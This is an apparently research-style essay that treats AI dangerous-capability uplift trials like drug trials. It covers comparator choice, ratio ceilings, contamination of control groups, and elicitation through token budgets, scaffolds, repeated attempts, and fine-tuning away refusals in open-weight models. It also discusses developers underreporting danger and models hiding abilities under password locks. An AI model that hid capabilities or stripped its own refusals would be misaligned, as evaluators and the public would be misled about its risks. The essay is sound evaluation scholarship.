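The developer still does best with the smallest study when *M* is $80 million, but with the largest when *M* is $150 million. Extra power helps the developer only when missing the danger costs more than finding it, by enough to cover the added cost of a bigger study. Going from 200 participants to 1,000 is worthwhile once *M* passes about $123 million, and going from 1,000 to 2,000 once it passes about $140 million.

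The figures so far apply to a developer that knows its model is dangerous. If the developer thinks there is only a one in ten chance of that, *M* must exceed the $100 million cost of detection by about $229 million, instead of $23 million, before going from 200 to 1,000 participants is worth the money. The required *M* is also higher if safeguards would prevent only some of the harm. The actual *M* is lower if investigators would struggle to trace an attack back to the model.

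The largest harms raise a further problem because a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a release has a one in a thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm to everyone is $1 billion, ten times the $100 million that detection costs the developer. But if the company is worth $50 billion, its own expected loss is at most $50 million, which is less than the cost of detection, so it still prefers the small study.

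Insurers might encourage careful testing by charging more for poorly tested models, but they may be unable to cover catastrophic harms. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer and perhaps of the whole industry. Liability therefore gives developers a stronger incentive to test carefully for moderate harms than for the catastrophes that dangerous capability assessments are mainly meant to address.

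A different decision rule can change the developer's incentive even without liability. In the model, the developer may release freely after a null result. If it instead had to apply safeguards until a study ruled the danger out, a small study would almost never spare it the $100 million, and a developer confident that its AI was safe would want a large one. OpenAI followed such a rule with Astra. The rule does not change the incentives for other design choices, such as elicitation, and a large study with poor elicitation could produce a precise estimate that is far too low.

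### Why a developer might want an alarming result

Customers may well want a model for the same abilities that make it dangerous, whereas nobody buys a drug for its side effects. An AI that can find unknown flaws in software is useful to the people who defend that software, and one that can troubleshoot laboratory work is useful to drug researchers. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that alarming test results help developers because they imply that a model is powerful and support claims of rapid progress towards human-level AI. Developers can amplify such results by choosing what to feature in system cards and how to give outside testers access to a model. Leicht offers no sales or investment figures, so the size of this effect is unknown, but it clearly works against the interest in finding little dangerous capability.

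A developer may benefit most from a striking result that falls just short of a capability threshold. The publicity value of a result may rise steadily with the ability it shows, while most of the drawbacks come when the model crosses the threshold. Leicht describes something similar, in which companies use "somewhat scary" results to their advantage and release the models anyway.

An announcement that a model has crossed a threshold, or might have, can still be good publicity. It is harder to dismiss as advertising when the company also accepts real costs, as OpenAI did with Astra. Those costs make an exaggerated warning an expensive way to attract customers, though we can't infer the company's motives from them.

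A missed danger can harm a company well beyond any court award, because it may lose customers, staff and the goodwill of regulators. Outside scrutiny makes a poor test more likely to be discovered, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes provisions for external review of the company's risk reports. The payoff model also leaves out Anthropic's duties as a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against its stated public purpose. How much that duty changes in practice depends on the directors. The prospectus is weak evidence of the company's candour about danger, because investors can sue a company that leaves out an important risk.

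Commercial pressure is much simpler for ordinary abilities, because buyers and investors reward high scores. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues model a developer rewarded for its published score, and prove that a fixed, public set of tasks gives it no incentive to improve at anything outside the set. On a dangerous capability test, where a high score hurts the developer, the same reasoning suggests that a developer would gain by suppressing the tested skills and leaving similar ones alone.

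Many system cards report tests of both commercial and dangerous capabilities. If a developer gave its model an elaborate scaffold and a large token budget for the coding benchmarks but a simple scaffold and a small budget for the cyberattack tasks, a reader has good reason to ask why.

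## What should people with AI access be compared with?

A sponsor can improve its drug's results by comparing it with a weak rival, or with a good rival at the wrong dose. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres et al., 2006) looked for such choices in 42 reports of head-to-head trials of newer antipsychotics, which treat schizophrenia. Two physicians read 30 abstracts of company-funded trials, with the drugs' names and doses hidden, and judged which drug had done better. They chose the sponsor's drug in 27. Trials of the same two drugs could reach opposite conclusions depending on which manufacturer paid.

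Dosing may explain some of this. Olanzapine works best at 20 milligrams a day, but several trials capped it at 15. Others gave patients with treatment-resistant illness average clozapine doses below 400 milligrams, although such patients had done well on 600 or even 900. The choice of patients can also put the comparison drug at a disadvantage. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when some newer drugs were tested against it, and the trial reports seldom stated whether the trials had excluded people who had already taken it without success.

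Heres and colleagues stress that they can't prove these choices changed the results, and they describe most of the problems as subtle. At least some of the sponsors who reported a win did have the better drug. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* pooled 78 studies with 13,558 participants and found olanzapine more effective than risperidone, and risperidone more effective than quetiapine.

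### Making side effects look mild

A sponsor can make its drug look safer by giving the rival drug at too high a dose. Haloperidol, an older antipsychotic that often served as the control in trials of newer ones, can cause stiffness, tremor and restlessness, and the risk rises with the dose. Suppose these problems affect 15% of patients on a new drug, 15% on 5 milligrams of haloperidol a day, and 45% on 20 milligrams. (The percentages are invented, but the doses are the two ends of the recommended range that Heres and colleagues used.) A company that chooses the low dose will find no difference, but if it chooses the high dose, it can advertise that its drug causes a third as many movement problems, even though the same share of its own patients had them in both cases.

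Risperidone's competitors may have benefited in this way. Its manufacturer's own trials used 2 to 6 milligrams a day, while competitors' trials consistently used more risperidone, and some allowed up to 12 milligrams. Doses above 8 milligrams cause more movement problems without working any better.

In CATIE, a large publicly funded US trial, the control group took another older drug, perphenazine, at a modest dose. MDedge's *CATIE's surprises* gives the dose as about 21 milligrams a day, compared with an old community standard of 36 to 64. Side effects did not lead patients on perphenazine to stop treatment significantly sooner than patients on any of the four newer drugs. The modest dose was probably only part of the reason, because perphenazine is also gentler than haloperidol.

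In an AI trial, a high success rate in the control group makes the model look harmless, just as comparing a new antipsychotic with a high dose of haloperidol makes the new drug look safer.

### Comparators in use for AI

| What the control group has | What the comparison measures | Likely size of the measured uplift |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | Everything the model provides, including facts that a search engine would find | Largest |
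| The internet without AI | What AI adds to search engines, textbooks and databases | Large |
| "2023 level" resources | What has become possible since 2023 | Large, but smaller if AI models from 2023 count as resources |
| The previous model | What the new version adds to the last one | Small |
| Models already public | What a release adds to what anyone can already use | Small, and possibly zero |

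A control group with no tools makes almost any model look dangerous, because real attackers can at least use a search engine. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends giving controls the ordinary resources they would have in practice. Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues described some studies that went further and gave control groups access to human experts or other specialised software.

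The "2023 level" is meant to keep the comparison fixed while AI improves. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out that this level is hard to recreate. Search engines now include AI answers, and AI has written a growing share of the pages they find. It is also unclear whether the baseline includes AI models from 2023. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic measures uplift against "tools available in 2023, when AI models were much less capable". That wording suggests the baseline does include them, which would mean including GPT-4, but the controls in the card's virology trial had only the internet.

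Anthropic has increasingly judged new models against its own recent ones. It describes Claude Opus 5 in the model's card (July 2026) as "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, which was already public. Anthropic also reports that the biology experts who had tested both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 rated Mythos 5.1 equal to or below Mythos 5.

The same experts also used a scale that doesn't depend on any earlier model. It runs from 0, for nothing useful beyond textbooks and simple web searches, to 4, for rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The median biology score was 2 for both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.1. A scale tied to human expertise is less likely to shift as AI improves, but it relies on experts' opinions of what a model contributed rather than a measured difference.

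### One success rate, three different uplifts

Suppose 60% of the people who have access to a model complete a task. The table shows the uplift for three possible control groups.

| Success in the control group | Difference | Ratio | Highest possible ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 points | 6 | 10 | 13.5 |
| 25% | 35 points | 2.4 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 10 points | 1.2 | 2 | 1.5 |

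A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the control group's is at most 100% divided by the control group's rate. If the control group succeeds 25% of the time, the highest possible ratio is 4. A developer that treats a ratio of 5 as the sign of danger would then pass a model that enabled every participant to succeed. A ratio of 5 is possible only when the control rate is 20% or lower.

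A developer could avoid the ceiling by using the odds ratio, which has no upper limit, or by setting its threshold as a success rate for people with the model. It could also make the task harder so that fewer controls succeed, but if the task is too hard, very few people in either group will succeed, as happened in the Active Site trial.

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the plain ratio. It is easy to understand, and they argue that because it has no units, it allows comparisons between studies that measure performance differently. The 100% ceiling on scores weakens that argument, since a ratio of 2 could mean a rise from 5% to 10% or from 50% to 100%.

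The ratio becomes infinite if nobody in the control group succeeds. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has given people an ability they did not have before. But when groups are small, a control group with no successes can easily occur by chance. If each group has ten people and everyone has a 5% chance of success with or without AI, there is a 24% probability that nobody in the control group succeeds and at least one person in the AI group does.

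### Claude Opus 4 against the internet

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups also had one of the two models, with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric.

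The control group scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic reports these results as uplifts of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure.

According to Anthropic's threat analysis, an uplift of 5 times or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk, while an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. But the controls scored 25%, so even perfect plans from everyone in the Opus 4 group would have given an uplift of only 4 times. If "raw uplift" means the difference between the two groups' scores, it could not have exceeded 0.75, which is also below the upper threshold.

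Anthropic acknowledged that a written plan is a much weaker proxy for a real attack than its threat analysis assumed, and said it had kept a similar threshold to be conservative. The 2.8 limit may well have been conservative, since a group could exceed it by scoring just over 70%.

The flaw in the upper threshold doesn't seem to have affected the decision. Opus 4's ratio was below even the 2.8 limit, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the danger, and released the model with stronger safeguards. It released Sonnet 4 without them. The Sonnet 4 group had used an earlier, probably less capable version of the model, so the released version's uplift may have been higher than 1.70.

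The Opus 4 ratio also depends heavily on the control average, which Anthropic gives as 25% plus or minus 13 points. Had the controls averaged 22%, the ratio would have been about 2.9, above the limit for acceptable risk. At 12%, the lower end of the range, it would have passed 5. The difference in scores is less sensitive to the control average. It was 38 points, and would have been 41 with controls at 22% and 51 with controls at 12%.

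If Anthropic had instead used the Sonnet 4 group as the control, the same Opus 4 plans would have given an uplift of 1.5 times, which sounds modest.

### Mythos Preview against the internet and against Opus 4.6

A year later Anthropic ran a trial that did include an older model. It gave biologists with PhD-level training, but no experience of biological weapons or defence, 16 hours each to write a full laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders counted how many of 18 critical failures each protocol contained, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

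| Group | Size | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 6 | Significantly more than with Mythos Preview |
| Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Mythos Preview gave biologists a statistically significant advantage over the internet. Protocols written with it also had an average of 2.3 fewer failures out of 18 than those written with Opus 4.6. Anthropic describes them as better "on average" and uses "significantly" only for the comparison with the internet. The best protocol in each of the two AI groups had two critical failures. The comparison with the internet therefore indicates that AI helps with this task. Mythos Preview probably also helps more than its predecessor, but by an uncertain amount.

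The size of the improvement also depends on which predecessor is used for comparison. People with Opus 4.5 made fewer critical failures than people with the newer Opus 4.6, so the improvement is 1.3 failures against Opus 4.5, compared with 2.3 against Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 group may have done better by chance, since the groups were small, or because its participants could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three.

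Anthropic's own test for a notable result used neither comparison. It required the Mythos Preview group to average fewer than 1.8 critical failures, and the group averaged 4.3. A fixed standard like this can't drift when models improve and avoids the problem of a ratio ceiling, but it doesn't show how much of the performance came from the model.

### When nobody works without the model

The internet-only groups in Anthropic's trials have been getting smaller. The group had 11 people in the Opus 4.5 trial and six in the Mythos Preview trial. For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet, and reported significant uplift. The card for Mythos 5.1 reports no internet-only group. This leaves less and less direct evidence about what people can do without AI. The trials set different tasks, though, so the numbers don't show that Anthropic was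 steadily weakening one test.

Some exercises have used estimates instead of a control group. Anthropic paired biologists with people skilled at using AI and asked them to design a way to protect rice from an engineered crop disease. The pairs finished in 16 hours with Mythos 5. Expert graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools. Seven of the nine participants in the Mythos 5.1 version of the exercise rated the task impossible without the model.

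Such estimates suggest a large effect, but nobody attempted the task without AI. In a drug trial, patients' estimates of how ill they would have been without the drug would not persuade a regulator that it works.

The exercise instead compared specialists in plant disease with general biologists, all of whom had Mythos 5. Two of the three generalist teams outscored all three specialist teams. This comparison suits Anthropic's higher threshold, CB-2, because that threshold concerns whether a model can replace scarce experts. With only three teams on each side, the result is more a reason for concern than a reliable estimate.

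### How small steps add up

Suppose 10% of people succeed at a dangerous task with the internet alone, and a developer accepts any model whose uplift over its predecessor is below 1.5 times. The developer then releases five successive models, each with an uplift of 1.4 times. The success rate rises from 10% to 14%, 20%, 27%, 38% and 54%. All five models pass, but together they make success more than five times as likely.

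Medicine has a similar problem, known as biocreep. A non-inferiority trial tries to show that a new drug loses no more than a certain amount of an established drug's benefit. The company fixes this amount, called the margin, in advance. If the new drug passes, it may become the standard for later drugs. Heres and colleagues criticise trials that would have accepted a new antipsychotic with only a little over 60% of the effect of the drug it was compared with. If three drugs in a row each kept 60% of the effect of the one before, the third would have about 22% of the original benefit. A fourth would have about 13%, and might be hard to tell from a placebo.

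The AI equivalent of biocreep is a slowly growing danger rather than the gradual loss of a benefit. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem, in which small changes in the reference point hide a large change in what models can do.

One of Anthropic's own benchmarks could allow this. In another Mythos Preview trial, ten biologists used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Anthropic would have called the result notable if even one plan was credible, owed a lot to the model, and was "distinguishable from prior model generations". No plan both owed a lot to the model and was likely to succeed, so the last condition made no difference. It could matter in a later trial if several models in a row each helped people slightly more than the last. Someone might then produce a workable plan that was still not clearly different from plans made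 with the previous generation of models.

A developer can also use an earlier model as a reason to run fewer tests. Anthropic ran no uplift trial for Claude Opus 4.8 because automated tests suggested that it was no more capable than Mythos Preview in the areas of concern. The card still gives the best models of 2023 as an example of its baseline. The reasoning is fair if the earlier assessment was sound, since a weaker model should add no more risk than a stronger one. But the case for Opus 4.8 then depends on the assessment of Mythos Preview, including any mistakes in it and the uncertainty of a trial with six controls.

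Anthropic had not made the previous model, Mythos Preview, generally available, so showing that Opus 4.8 was no more capable did not show that releasing Opus 4.8 would add nothing to what the public already had. Anthropic partly addresses this problem by arguing that the risk from new kinds of biological weapon would have stayed low even if it had released Mythos Preview to everyone.

### The case for a current comparator

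A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what that release would change. If attackers can already reach a 55% success rate with a public model and would reach 60% with the new one, withholding the new model prevents at most a five-point rise. If the control group in a trial had only the internet and succeeded 10% of the time, the trial would measure a 50-point increase, but attackers could get 45 of those points from the public model even if the developer cancelled the release.

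An old comparator also becomes uninformative once every serious model beats it. Each new trial would then show a large uplift, and the developer couldn't tell a minor update from a major advance. The practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed worried about outdated baselines for this reason, and also about gradual drift.

This argument is strong when the public model gives attackers what the trial gives its participants. Often it doesn't, because developers usually run these trials on models without safeguards, while most of the public can use them only with safeguards on. If refusals hold attackers with the public model to 20%, a new model whose safeguards fail could add 40 points instead of five. The fairest current comparator is therefore whatever a determined attacker can obtain, such as a model with freely downloadable weights, in the form the attacker would use.

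Competition further weakens the argument. Each company can truthfully say that its model adds little danger beyond that of its rivals' released models, and all can keep saying so while the total danger rises. A company can even use its own previous model as a baseline, although it could often make that model less dangerous by strengthening the safeguards.

Paskov and colleagues distinguish the control, which is the group within a study used to measure the AI's effect, from the baseline, which is the reference point for comparing results across studies and over time. A developer can therefore give the control group a current model and still report the total change since a fixed date. The comparison with a current model better measures what one release adds, but the comparison with a fixed date is a better basis for deciding how strong the safeguards should be, because similar help from last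 year's model doesn't reduce the harm an attacker can do. If a developer reports only one of the two, a passing result needs the most caution when it is based on comparison with a predecessor.

### Control participants who use AI anyway

Someone in the internet group of an AI trial can open a chatbot at home, whereas a patient in the placebo group of a drug trial usually can't get the experimental drug. For this reason, an expert quoted by Paskov and colleagues expects cheating to be a much bigger problem in uplift studies than in drug trials. McCaslin and colleagues add that cash bonuses for good results, which researchers use to imitate an attacker's motivation, also give controls a reason to break the rules. Controls may also get AI help unintentionally, from a search engine's AI summaries or a conversation with someone in the other group.

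This contamination makes uplift look smaller. Suppose the true success rates are 60% with AI and 10% without it, and one in five control participants secretly uses AI and benefits fully. The control group's success rate rises to 20%, so the difference falls from 50 percentage points to 40 and the ratio falls from 6 to 3.

A drug sponsor testing for a benefit has a strong incentive to keep its drug away from the control group, because leaks would hide the effect it wants to show. An AI developer hoping for a small effect lacks that incentive, so outside readers should look for evidence that it tried to keep AI away from its control group. Active Site blocked AI tools with firewalls. Practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed also suggested restricted laptops, separate schedules for the two groups, and an amnesty after the study, letting participants admit to using AI without losing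 their pay or bonus.

Excluding controls who admit using AI can bias the result, as can any exclusion after random assignment. Medical statisticians can instead keep everyone in their assigned group and divide the difference in success rates by the difference in AI use. In the example, everyone in the AI group and 20% of the controls used AI, so dividing the 40-point difference by 0.8 gives the true effect of 50 points. The correction works only if the researchers know how many people cheated and if AI helped the cheaters as much as it helped everyone else.

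### A third group in which the model works alone

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions: people without AI, people with AI, and the AI by itself. Trials of combination drugs are often similar, testing each ingredient separately as well as the two together, because one ingredient might produce the whole benefit. If people with a model do well, the AI-only condition helps to show whether they worked productively with the model or mostly copied its answer. Vaccaro and colleagues call the result synergy only if people with AI outperform both people without it and the AI alone.

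The Mythos Preview virology trial found no sign that biologists and the model did better together than the model did alone. The model alone averaged 4.0 critical failures, against 4.3 for the biologists who used it. The model's five protocols ranked between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the biologists' results. Five runs are too few to show that the biologists made the results worse, but they suggest that most of the ability came from the model. A developer that tested only people with AI could underestimate what the same model would do for someone who let it work without interruption.

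The model-alone group is also much easier to repeat. A developer can give an archived model and a new one the same task on the same day, with no recruitment and no risk that participants have become better at using AI since the last trial. This makes the group a useful check on drift, but it can't replace a human control group because it doesn't show what people could achieve without the model. It is also of limited use for tasks such as those in the Active Site trial, where people must do the laboratory work by hand.

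## Is elicitation effort like a dose?

A doctor can state a drug's dose in milligrams, but elicitation effort has no single unit because testers can increase it in several ways, each of which affects the score differently. The table lists six of these ways and what an attacker would need to use each one.

| Way of pushing harder | Effect on the score | What an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| A larger token budget | The model can finish longer tasks and recover from mistakes | Money |
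| A better scaffold and more tools | The model can run code, look things up and keep track of its progress | Programming skill, or a scaffold that someone has published |
| More attempts | The chance of at least one success rises | Money, and a target that doesn't notice failures |
| Removing refusals | The model answers questions it would otherwise decline | Little, if the model is free to download |
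| Extra training | The model gets better at one kind of task | Data, expertise and computing power |
| A more skilled user | The model gets better instructions, and someone catches its errors | Experience, which can take years to acquire |

Scaffolds and tools can greatly improve how well a model performs on a test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), cites researchers who raised a model's score on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times, partly by letting it use tools and reason step by step. A 20-fold rise means the original score was at most a twentieth of what the model could achieve, and no more than 5% if the scale ends at 100%.

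Refusals can hide just as much capability. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, on a set of long questions about biological threats. The released version scored zero because it refused to answer, so its score gave no information about what it knew. After OpenAI trained it to comply and gave it extra practice in biology, it beat the human expert baseline of about 20%.

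The user's skill is harder to isolate. *RangeFactory* (2026) offers a rough substitute by varying how much AI agents are told about the simulated networks they try to break into. All four models did substantially better when told which services the network ran and which published flaws those services had, which an expert user could often tell them but a novice could not. Even with this information, the best model failed on nearly half the networks.

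Effort on one part of elicitation doesn't make up for neglect of another. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) studied how well extra training recovers an ability that a model has learned to hide. It warns that such training can't show how much a model would gain from tools, a scaffold or a much larger training run. The parts also interact. A model can use a very large token budget only if its scaffold summarises earlier work, because otherwise that work no longer fits in the model's context window.

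### Token budgets in cyber tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how scores change with the token budget in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. Seven models attacked two simulated networks, known as cyber ranges. The attack on a corporate network had 32 steps, and the one on an industrial control system had seven. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, which takes no particular technical skill, improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau.

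Performance rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same amount. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, completed an average of 9.8 steps of the corporate attack with 10 million tokens. A 59% improvement would raise that to about 15.6 steps, or 1.7 more for each doubling. The first extra 1.7 steps would take another 10 million tokens, the next 1.7 another 20 million, and the 1.7 after that another 40 million.

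AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that AISI and the security company Irregular found the same pattern on smaller, self-contained tasks. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded these as beyond the models' ability. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could be enough to cross a capability threshold.

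AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect as a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would take. For the best recent models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is less certain because it probably involves some extrapolation. The longest task in the suite took 12 hours when AISI described it in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

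AISI uses the lower cap in some of its work because, without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon for them or compare one model with another. Drug researchers have a similar problem when they compare two drugs at doses where both have reached their full effect. A low cap can therefore be suitable for ranking models even when it is unsuitable for deciding whether one of them is dangerous.

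A low token cap reduces performance on long tasks first. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time a skilled person would need, from millions for an hour's work to billions for a week's. AISI estimates that the 32-step attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model it tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A token cap is therefore more like the length of a drug trial than the dose. A two-week trial will miss the benefit of a drug that takes six weeks to work, even if every patient takes the right dose.

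Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons a model may use more tokens. The task may be larger, or the model may be spending more on the same task relative to what a human would cost. Only the second is much like raising a dose.

### Budgets for other kinds of task

Extra tokens don't help on every benchmark. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested models on seven benchmarks, including AISI's cyber tasks. On the five non-cyber benchmarks, it compared scores at a typical published token budget with scores at a larger one.

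| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (tasks at a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
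| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two software benchmarks gained little because their typical budgets were already large. On the same benchmarks, AISI reports a gain of about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. A developer could truthfully report either result, and a reader who didn't know the starting budget might draw opposite conclusions about whether more tokens help, depending on which result was reported.

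On HealthBench, by contrast, a token budget more than 600 times as large added almost nothing. Extra tokens seem to help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code, and a model answering medical questions without tools has no such check. On HealthBench, models sometimes reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. But the study used only one simple scaffold, and a better one might have produced larger gains.

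This makes it risky to apply the cyber results to biology. Much of a biological assessment consists of questions that give the model no immediate feedback, so a larger budget may add little. OpenAI found no improvement on a multiple-choice biology test when it ran gpt-oss many times on each question and took the most common answer. A model that designs DNA sequences and has software to score them may behave more like a model writing code.

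The study also qualifies AISI's finding that cyber performance did not plateau. On the 32-step attack, two of five models levelled off before 100 million tokens, and the other three were still improving. Of the two that levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to have reached the limit of its ability, while Claude Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps.

Newer models generally benefit more from a large token budget than older ones. AISI found that the trend in cyber time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A developer that tests each new model with the same small budget as its predecessor may therefore underestimate the new one by more and report too small an improvement, even though the comparison looks fair. This adds to the problem of small steps between releases.

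### What repeated attempts add

An attacker may need to succeed only once. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that all *k* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success (*p* = 5%), the chance of at least one success is 40% in ten attempts and 92% in fifty. A developer that makes only five attempts has a 77% chance of seeing no successes. AISI reports that Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on Cooling Tower, a harder cyber range. If its true success rate is 30%, an attacker with five attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

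Applying the formula to an average success rate can exaggerate the danger. Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts across a set of 100 tasks. If it has a 5% chance on every task, fifty attempts at each would solve about 92 of them. If it has a 10% chance on half the tasks and none on the other half, the same number of attempts would solve about 50. If it always solves five tasks and never solves the other 95, it will solve five however often it tries. Testers can tell these cases apart only by reporting results for each task.

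Attempts are also not independent when a model repeats its mistakes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* let models submit multiple answers within one run and ended the run after three essentially identical answers in a row. On four of the five benchmarks, more than 90% of runs without feedback ended this way. Starting a new run avoids some of this repetition, but the model still has the same gaps in its knowledge.

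An attacker must decide whether to use a fixed budget for one long run or several short ones. In AISI's example, 25 attempts of 2 million tokens use as many tokens as one attempt of 50 million. The formula gives the short attempts a 72% chance of at least one success, against 30% for the long one. But if the task can't be done in 2 million tokens, all 25 attempts will fail. In the benchmark study, splitting the budget into ten runs raised the average success rate by 28 percentage points on HealthBench and 19 on Humanity's Last Exam, but by only 3 on FrontierMath, where the three newest models did worse with ten runs than with one long run. A thorough test would therefore include both long and short runs.

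Repeated attempts are a realistic threat when each one takes little time or money, the attacker can recognise a success, and failures have no consequences. All these conditions hold when an attacker uses a private computer to search public code for flaws. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. They thought a well-resourced attacker might manage that many in private, but someone trying to stay hidden on a live system probably wouldn't.

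Laboratory work is much less suited to repetition, because each attempt uses up materials and may take weeks. Someone who asks a model for fifty versions of a protocol also has no quick way to find the one that works. Testers can overlook this difficulty and make a model look more dangerous than it is by giving it feedback that an attacker may not have. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 percentage points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and only 9 when it didn't. The gain for an attacker without an answer key would be closer to the second figure.

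### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI went well beyond ordinary testing before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download and alter the numbers that determine its behaviour, and OpenAI can't later withdraw it or block its users. Wallace and colleagues therefore tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could, a procedure they call malicious fine-tuning.

They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking puzzles, with access to a computer terminal. Both were trained with the same system that OpenAI uses for its products.

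Biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. Cyber scores hardly changed. The original model had never refused the cyber tasks, and the browser rarely helped with them. Most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon, which OpenAI had tried to correct in earlier training. Several other methods, including more attempts at each step, added no more than four percentage points each.

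The retrained model was still weaker overall than OpenAI's o3 on the company's own tests, and about equal to it on biology tests run with SecureBio. OpenAI had already placed o3 below its "High" threshold. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached "High" in either field, even after this training. OpenAI released gpt-oss.

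This is much better evidence than a test of the released version would have been, and a company that only wanted a low score would have had no reason to run it. It still isn't a true worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their scaffolds were simple, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring the biological material OpenAI filtered out of the original training data. Cyber results for later models also suggest that extra computing power may help a successor more than it helped gpt-oss.

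### How much elicitation is enough?

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind define elicitation as finding the score a model can reach with an amount of improvement "comparable to what a motivated bad actor would carry out". They say more effort than that would probably be too conservative and a poor use of resources. They accept that testers can always find further improvements, and leave open how much effort is appropriate.

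Other developers have adopted similar but imprecise standards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy that ties the resources for elicitation to those available to the attackers the developer has in mind. The review gives the policy 75% on this point because it doesn't specify what resources the developer assumes attackers have, or how much computing power the developer would use for extra training.

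The attacker a developer has in mind matters a great deal. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the US think tank CSIS, points out that one model can pose very different risks in the hands of a novice, a trained expert, a well-equipped organisation and a state. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that testers can probably get more out of a model than amateurs can, but may not match a state, whose true abilities are secret. It adds that a state may have less use for the model, since it can often pursue its aims directly unless the AI exceeds human ability.

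A sensible standard would set each part of the dose separately, according to who is assumed to be misusing the model. Tokens are cheap and take no skill to use, so even a test of what an amateur could do should include a large token budget and the best public scaffold. If the model is open-weight, the test should use a version that doesn't refuse, because people can easily undo refusal training. A million dollars of specialised training belongs in a test of what a wealthy group could do.

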